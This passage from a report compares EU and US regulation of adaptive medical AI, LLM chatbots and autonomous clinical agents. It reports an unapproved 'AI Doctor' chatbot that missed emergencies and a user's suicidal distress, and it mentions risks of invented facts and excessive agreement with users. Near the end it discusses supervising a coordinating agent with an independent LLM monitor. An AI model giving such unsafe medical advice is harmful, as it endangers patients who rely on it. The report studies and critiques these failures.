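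Under FDA rules, a maker without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new model with different sensitivity probably could, so the maker files a new 510(k). If the review took 134 days, the median for AI devices, hospitals would spend that time using the old model, which misses 35 cases in 500, while the new one misses 25. The maker could include a PCCP in this submission to avoid the same wait next time.

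In the EU, the maker uses its quality system to assess the change. If the change is substantial, the notified body has to reassess the device before release, even if it meets the maker's own minimum standard. From August 2028, Article 43(4) of the AI Act might exempt the maker from a new assessment under that Act, but this is uncertain because the model does not learn while in use. Under the proposed MDR revision, the maker could agree on a plan with its notified body and follow much the same process as in the US.

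### Where the plans may fall short

PCCPs work best for changes that a maker can foresee and test one at a time. A model that changes after every patient, or differently in each hospital, has no single version to test. The FDA will consider plans for automatic and local updates, but suggests that makers set clear limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency first. PCCPs may therefore be least useful for the real-time learning that most worried Gilbert and his co-authors. This has mattered little in practice so far, since Afdideh and colleagues report that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation.

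The requirements can also be strict for ordinary retraining. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The retraining was in its plan, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the accepted correct answer for each test case) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission.

A single floor may also be too lenient. In the invented example, sensitivity could fall from 95% back to 93% in a later update and still pass. Afdideh and colleagues built a system called AEGIS to catch such declines and tried it on a sepsis model. Sensitivity fell from 0.723 in the original model to 0.702 after data from another hospital entered the training set. This was still above the floor of 0.66, but AEGIS also allowed a drop of no more than 0.015 from the original, so it referred the new model for clinical review. The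 thresholds were illustrative and the researchers had engineered the decline, so the test shows that the decision rules work, but not that they would protect patients.

The same study tested whether AEGIS could detect when patients came from a different hospital. At its preset threshold, it needed batches of at least 500 patients to detect the difference every time. A small intensive care unit could take a long time to see that many patients. The method also detects only changes in the patient data, so it would miss a change in how those data relate to the disease.

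*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between the two systems as one between agility and accountability. In the US, a maker can update quickly, but more of the risk comes after release, when a decline in performance may go unnoticed. Good monitoring takes data and staff that not every hospital has. The EU demands more before sale, and its revised Product Liability Directive allows courts to presume a defect if a maker can't show adequate documentation or follow-up. This slows updates, so outdated models may stay in use. Lee and colleagues want to combine the two approaches, with shared categories of permissible change and a standard record for each update.

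This is a reasonable account of the risks, but it rests on legal comparison, not evidence about patients. Their explanation that the difference reflects American common law and European civil law is less convincing, because the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has a basis in an act of Congress and the European Commission now proposes to adopt a version of it.

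## Chatbots and agents: the gaps in each system

A retrained X-ray tool still does the job its maker described to the regulator. A chatbot built on an LLM will attempt almost any medical question, including many its maker never tested. In June 2023, Gilbert argued in the journal *Nature Medicine*, with Hugh Harvey, Tom Melvin, Erik Vollebregt and Paul Wicks, that LLM chatbots need approval as medical devices. TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023) outlines the paper, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

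1. Software for diagnosing or treating disease is a medical device in both the EU and the US.
2. Chatbots that give medical advice do this kind of work, so almost every medical use of an LLM comes under device law.
3. Nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of a chatbot's answers, or of the evidence behind them, so the chatbots of 2023 were not fit for approval.
4. Chatbots therefore need approval before they give medical advice. Developers might win it for a limited range of tools, if they design for accuracy and demonstrate safety and clinical benefit.

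Whether software needs approval depends only on what it is for, so even a perfectly accurate medical chatbot would need an assessment. The unreliability of chatbots affects whether they would pass.

Some chatbots and agents fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Others meet the definition but are on the market without approval, and a few may need a type of approval that existing procedures were not designed to give.

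### A chatbot with a disclaimer

The second step is easy to accept for an app sold as a symptom checker, but harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

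Two student authors, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this sentence does not settle the matter. Besides marketing, the FDA can consider a product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about its actual use. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health. Martin and Peile add that a lack of guardrails against self-diagnosis would be a design choice and therefore evidence of intended use.

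That last step is the weakest, since a missing safeguard may show carelessness as easily as intent. The upload feature is better evidence, because explaining a person's own results is much closer to diagnosis than providing a general article about the same test.

The US exemption for decision support covers only advice to professionals, so it doesn't apply to ChatGPT Health. The FDA's policy on general wellness products might cover part of ChatGPT Health. Broadly, software under this policy can claim to maintain or improve health if it does not refer to specific diseases, according to Digital Health Insights. That would include advice on sleep, but not an explanation of a diabetic user's blood results.

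In the EU, a judgment of 2 July 2026 makes disclaimers less reliable. The Court of Justice held that blank wristbands for printing with patient data are not medical devices. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* explains that the test for a medical device covers both the manufacturer's intended purpose and whether the product objectively performs a medical function. Osborne Clarke notes that the court also restated the line between administrative and clinical software. A chatbot that interprets symptoms looks clinical, but if a product must satisfy both parts of the test, its maker could still argue that it never intended a medical purpose.

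This gap is wider in the US, where some tools for professionals are also outside the definition. The law on consumer chatbots is unsettled in both the EU and the US, but doctors are already using them. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* reports that 72% of physicians used AI in practice in 2026, that much of this use involved consumer tools, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no CE mark as medical devices.

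### Accuracy and approvals since 2023

The claim that nobody could be certain about a chatbot's answers now looks weaker. In *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) tested Prof. Valmed, which answers clinicians' questions from a curated medical database. They asked it 130 questions from American neurology guidelines, four times each. The tool got 76.2% right, gave inaccurate answers to 14.6% and wrong ones to 6.9%, and refused the rest. The ratings varied between repetitions for only 17 questions, and the researchers found no meaningful problem with invented sources.

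Researchers can therefore measure both accuracy and consistency, at least for set questions, but in these tests more than one in five answers was inaccurate or wrong. The questions were also already public, so the model may have been trained on them. However, the tests date from June 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger.

Kirschner and colleagues compared Prof. Valmed with 16 other LLM set-ups. It did significantly better than eight and significantly worse than one, a commercial reasoning model restricted to two neurology websites. They conclude that the CE mark shows conformity with the rules but does not imply better answers. They also warn that certification may slow the adoption of newer models. The tool's only distinctive behaviour was refusing to answer three questions about diagnosing brain death, which may be a deliberate safety measure.

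Approvals have been slow to arrive. As of May 2025, Freyer and colleagues counted one LLM-based device in the EU, one in the UK and none in the US. Their UK entry rests on a 2023 trade article about a mental-health assistant, so it is the less certain of the two. The known cases now look like this:

| Product | Task | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health assistant | Supports mental health care | UK, 2023 |
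| Prof. Valmed | Answers clinicians' questions on diagnosis and treatment | EU, class IIb, 2025 |
| UpDoc | Talks patients through an insulin plan set by their doctor | US, 510(k), December 2025 |
| Tandem Coding Assistant | Produces diagnosis and procedure codes | EU, class IIa, February 2026 |
| Tandem AI Scribe | Writes notes during a consultation | EU, class IIa, after February 2026 |

VDE (2025) confirms that a notified body certified Prof. Valmed. VDE worked with the product's maker on the approval. The two later European entries come from Tandem Health's own announcement, *Tandem's AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR*.

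In November 2025 the FDA stated that it had authorised no generative AI device, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*. It cleared UpDoc the following month, but this clearance is easy to miss because the company announced it only on 25 June 2026. The description of UpDoc as the "first" with patient-facing LLMs comes from the company, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The Congressional Research Service still wrote in 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised any such device, though in March it had given a patient-facing tool from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which does not permit sale.

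UpDoc closely fits the 2023 prediction about limited designs. Patients with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the LLM handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from limits the doctor has set. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names an earlier insulin-dosing program as the predicate. It records usability and software testing but no clinical study. Any update under the device's predetermined change control plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

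The summary doesn't contain the term "large language model", so anyone searching the FDA's public files for LLM devices could miss this one, and perhaps others. AuntMinnie reports that the agency has promised to explore ways of tagging devices that contain such models.

Prof. Valmed takes questions from across medicine, so it is harder to reconcile with the view that only narrow tools can be approved. Freyer and colleagues accept that the generative tools approved so far come close to having broad capabilities.

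### Apps sold without approval

By 2024, Gilbert and his co-authors worried more about chatbot makers who never applied for approval than about whether chatbots could win it. In *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024), Freyer, Wiest and colleagues, with Gilbert as last author, called for frameworks suited to LLMs but also wanted regulators to enforce existing law in the meantime. They warned that if regulators held back for fear of confronting large technology companies, harm to the public would eventually force them to act, and the backlash could damage useful products too.

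Gilbert and two co-authors followed this with a study of LLM health applications, published in 2025. They searched two app stores and OpenAI's GPT Store on 7 November 2024, ran a web search and added examples from their own files. They listed 16 applications that were on the market or close to it, none of which was approved as a medical device in the EU or the US.

That does not make all 16 illegal, because some may not need approval. Possible examples are a tool for clinical documentation, one for routine tasks in care settings and a health information service from the World Health Organization. The list is also described as a selection, so it can't show how common unapproved apps are.

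The researchers looked closely at Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from a company in Hong Kong with an estimated 5 million or more downloads by June 2024. It had ranked among the 50 most popular free health apps on Google Play in the five largest EU countries, and among the top 100 in the US. Its "AI Doctor", which ran on GPT-4, let users choose between cartoon specialists and pay for questions with credits. An opening notice said the app was no substitute for professional advice, but the researchers judged it a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose. This is a much easier case than ChatGPT Health, since presenting the chatbot as a cardiologist contradicts the disclaimer.

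The researchers held three test conversations, which two physicians assessed:

- A user had chest pain that got worse on the stairs. The app raised possible heart trouble but advised booking a cardiologist and resting, when the user needed immediate care.
- A user was short of breath with chest pain after a long flight. The app suggested jet lag and missed a possible blood clot in the lung.
- A user had lost a sister to cancer, carried the same gene and wrote of not being able to go on. The app recommended talking to a health professional about the gene and did not recognise the distress.

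The physicians found the app's advice inappropriate in all three invented conversations. Three conversations with one app can't give an error rate, and the model behind it is now old. The download figure also counts everyone who installed the app, including people who only wanted to record their blood pressure. Still, the failures were serious, and a short test before release would have caught them.

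Neither system kept the app out, and 13 of the 16 products were available internationally. In theory, the gap is larger in the EU, because more kinds of software need approval there and national authorities share enforcement. The study has no data on whether the EU or the US enforces its rules better. It places part of the responsibility on app stores, which it describes as failing in their legal duty to stop unsafe medical apps reaching the public.

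### Agents without a pathway

A maker may want approval but be unable to find a suitable route, and better enforcement would not solve that problem. Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), again with Gilbert as last author, address it in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*. They use "agent" to mean an LLM connected to tools such as patient databases and image-analysis software. The agent selects which tools to use, handles errors and determines when the task is complete.

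Device law expects a fixed product with a narrow task and a human in charge, as TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) summarises the problem. An agent may combine tools in an order nobody tested, for a purpose its maker described only in general terms. The researchers propose remedies over different timescales:

- **Immediately**, regulators could extend enforcement discretion to agents. Alternatively, the law could classify some systems as non-devices even though they have a medical purpose.
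- **In the medium term**, makers could choose a voluntary alternative pathway, a review designed for this kind of product. Regulators would rely less on one assessment before sale and more on performance in real use. A maker guilty of misconduct could lose the privilege and have to use the ordinary route.
- **In the long term**, agents could earn autonomy as clinicians do. A system would begin under supervision and act more independently only after showing that it performs safely.

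Gilbert and his co-authors consider the medium-term options the most effective and realistic. They are sceptical about regulatory sandboxes because regulators could not provide the staff and commitment needed to supervise each trial if sandboxes were widely used.

Wider enforcement discretion is hard to reconcile with the 2024 demand that regulators enforce existing rules, unless it covers only low-risk products. Freyer and colleagues say in 2026 that it would require close surveillance to confirm that these products really are low-risk. But an agent that runs a complex clinical workflow by itself will seldom be low-risk, so discretion would help least with the agents the 2026 paper is about. Staged autonomy suits them much better, though someone would have to decide what counts as passing each stage.

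The intensive-care paper considers an even harder case, a system that coordinates other software across a whole unit. It might choose which prediction tool to run, alert the team, start an imaging request and write up the result. The authors could not assign such a system a risk class in either jurisdiction. The MDR's provision for packs of combined products assumes that the combination is static. The authors suggest approving each medical component separately and having an independent LLM system supervise the coordinator, with records that humans can audit and a way for them to intervene. This would help only if the supervisor does not make the same mistakes as the coordinator.

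This gap is harder to close in the EU because manufacturers there have no central regulator with whom to design a new pathway. In the US, the FDA can use enforcement discretion or the De Novo route. *Innovating global regulatory frameworks for generative AI in medical devices* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which Gilbert co-wrote with 15 others, calls for international collaboration on regulatory research.

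### AI that prescribes

In the US, Utah has gone ahead without the FDA, letting the company Doctronic use software to renew prescriptions autonomously under the state's regulatory sandbox. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the software meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing belongs to the practice of medicine, which states regulate. As of April 2026, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot.

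A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, but it had not left committee by then. Gilbert, Dai and Mathias had written about the proposal in March 2025, expressing "consternation" in their paper's title that it coincided with the cuts at the FDA. Autonomous prescribing would need experienced reviewers, and the agency was losing staff. Freyer and colleagues later cited the paper when noting that narrow systems with some autonomy exist but usually fall into high-risk classes.

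The dispute over who has authority is largely American. It may allow makers of agents to avoid device review, and it means that patients' protection depends on which state they live in.

### The FDA's August 2026 paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

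According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as less directive. Under that test, the advice in the Health Tracker conversations would be high-risk whatever the app's notice said.

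Testing would borrow from how hospitals and licensing boards assess clinicians. The FDA calls this approach "competency-based" in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The maker would first test the finished product against benchmarks for safety, clinical skill and reliability. Agents would face extra tests, such as whether they stop for human approval before an irreversible step. Clinical checks would follow, ranging from tests on old patient records to a prospective study for some devices.

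According to Innolitics, the FDA cites the 2025 agents paper as one source for this idea, which partly resembles the paper's proposal. Gilbert and his co-authors wanted a system to gain autonomy gradually as it proved itself in use, whereas the FDA would demand more evidence from a more autonomous product. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which is close to their adaptive pathways. Innolitics reports no plan for wider enforcement discretion or a separate voluntary route.

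The scheme also would not cover products outside the definition of a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but insists that the FDA should not use them to widen that definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups want developers to be accountable for safety and performance, since developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

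### Evidence before or after sale

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers get clearance, argues that most of the evidence should come from monitoring after launch rather than from premarket review. A study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, often months before anyone uses it. The company supplying the underlying LLM may later change it without the device maker's involvement. Monitoring can pick up failures that nobody predicted, and relying on it spares small companies a large expense before they have revenue. Innolitics has a commercial interest in lighter review, but its point about changing models is sound.

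Bressman agrees that device review is a poor fit for generative AI and prefers something like a medical licence, with entry standards followed by continuing checks. But he reaches a different conclusion about timing and wants developers to measure risks before deployment, including invented facts and excessive agreement with the user. He objects to companies that release first and promise to study performance later.

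The Health Tracker conversations support him on this point. A person who mistakes a blood clot for jet lag may never report the error, so monitoring could miss the cases that matter most. UpDoc's clearance also suggests that premarket review need not be ruinous for a tightly limited tool, since the FDA's summary lists no clinical study. The case for relying mainly on monitoring is stronger for agents in hospitals, where staff can check a sample of decisions and the range of possible tasks is too large to test in advance.

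The FDA may not be able or willing to make that exchange. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing procedures, but those for monitoring may need new legal authority. The agency has told makers before that later data could fill gaps in the evidence for approval, but in her experience it has been reluctant to allow this. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also have doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.
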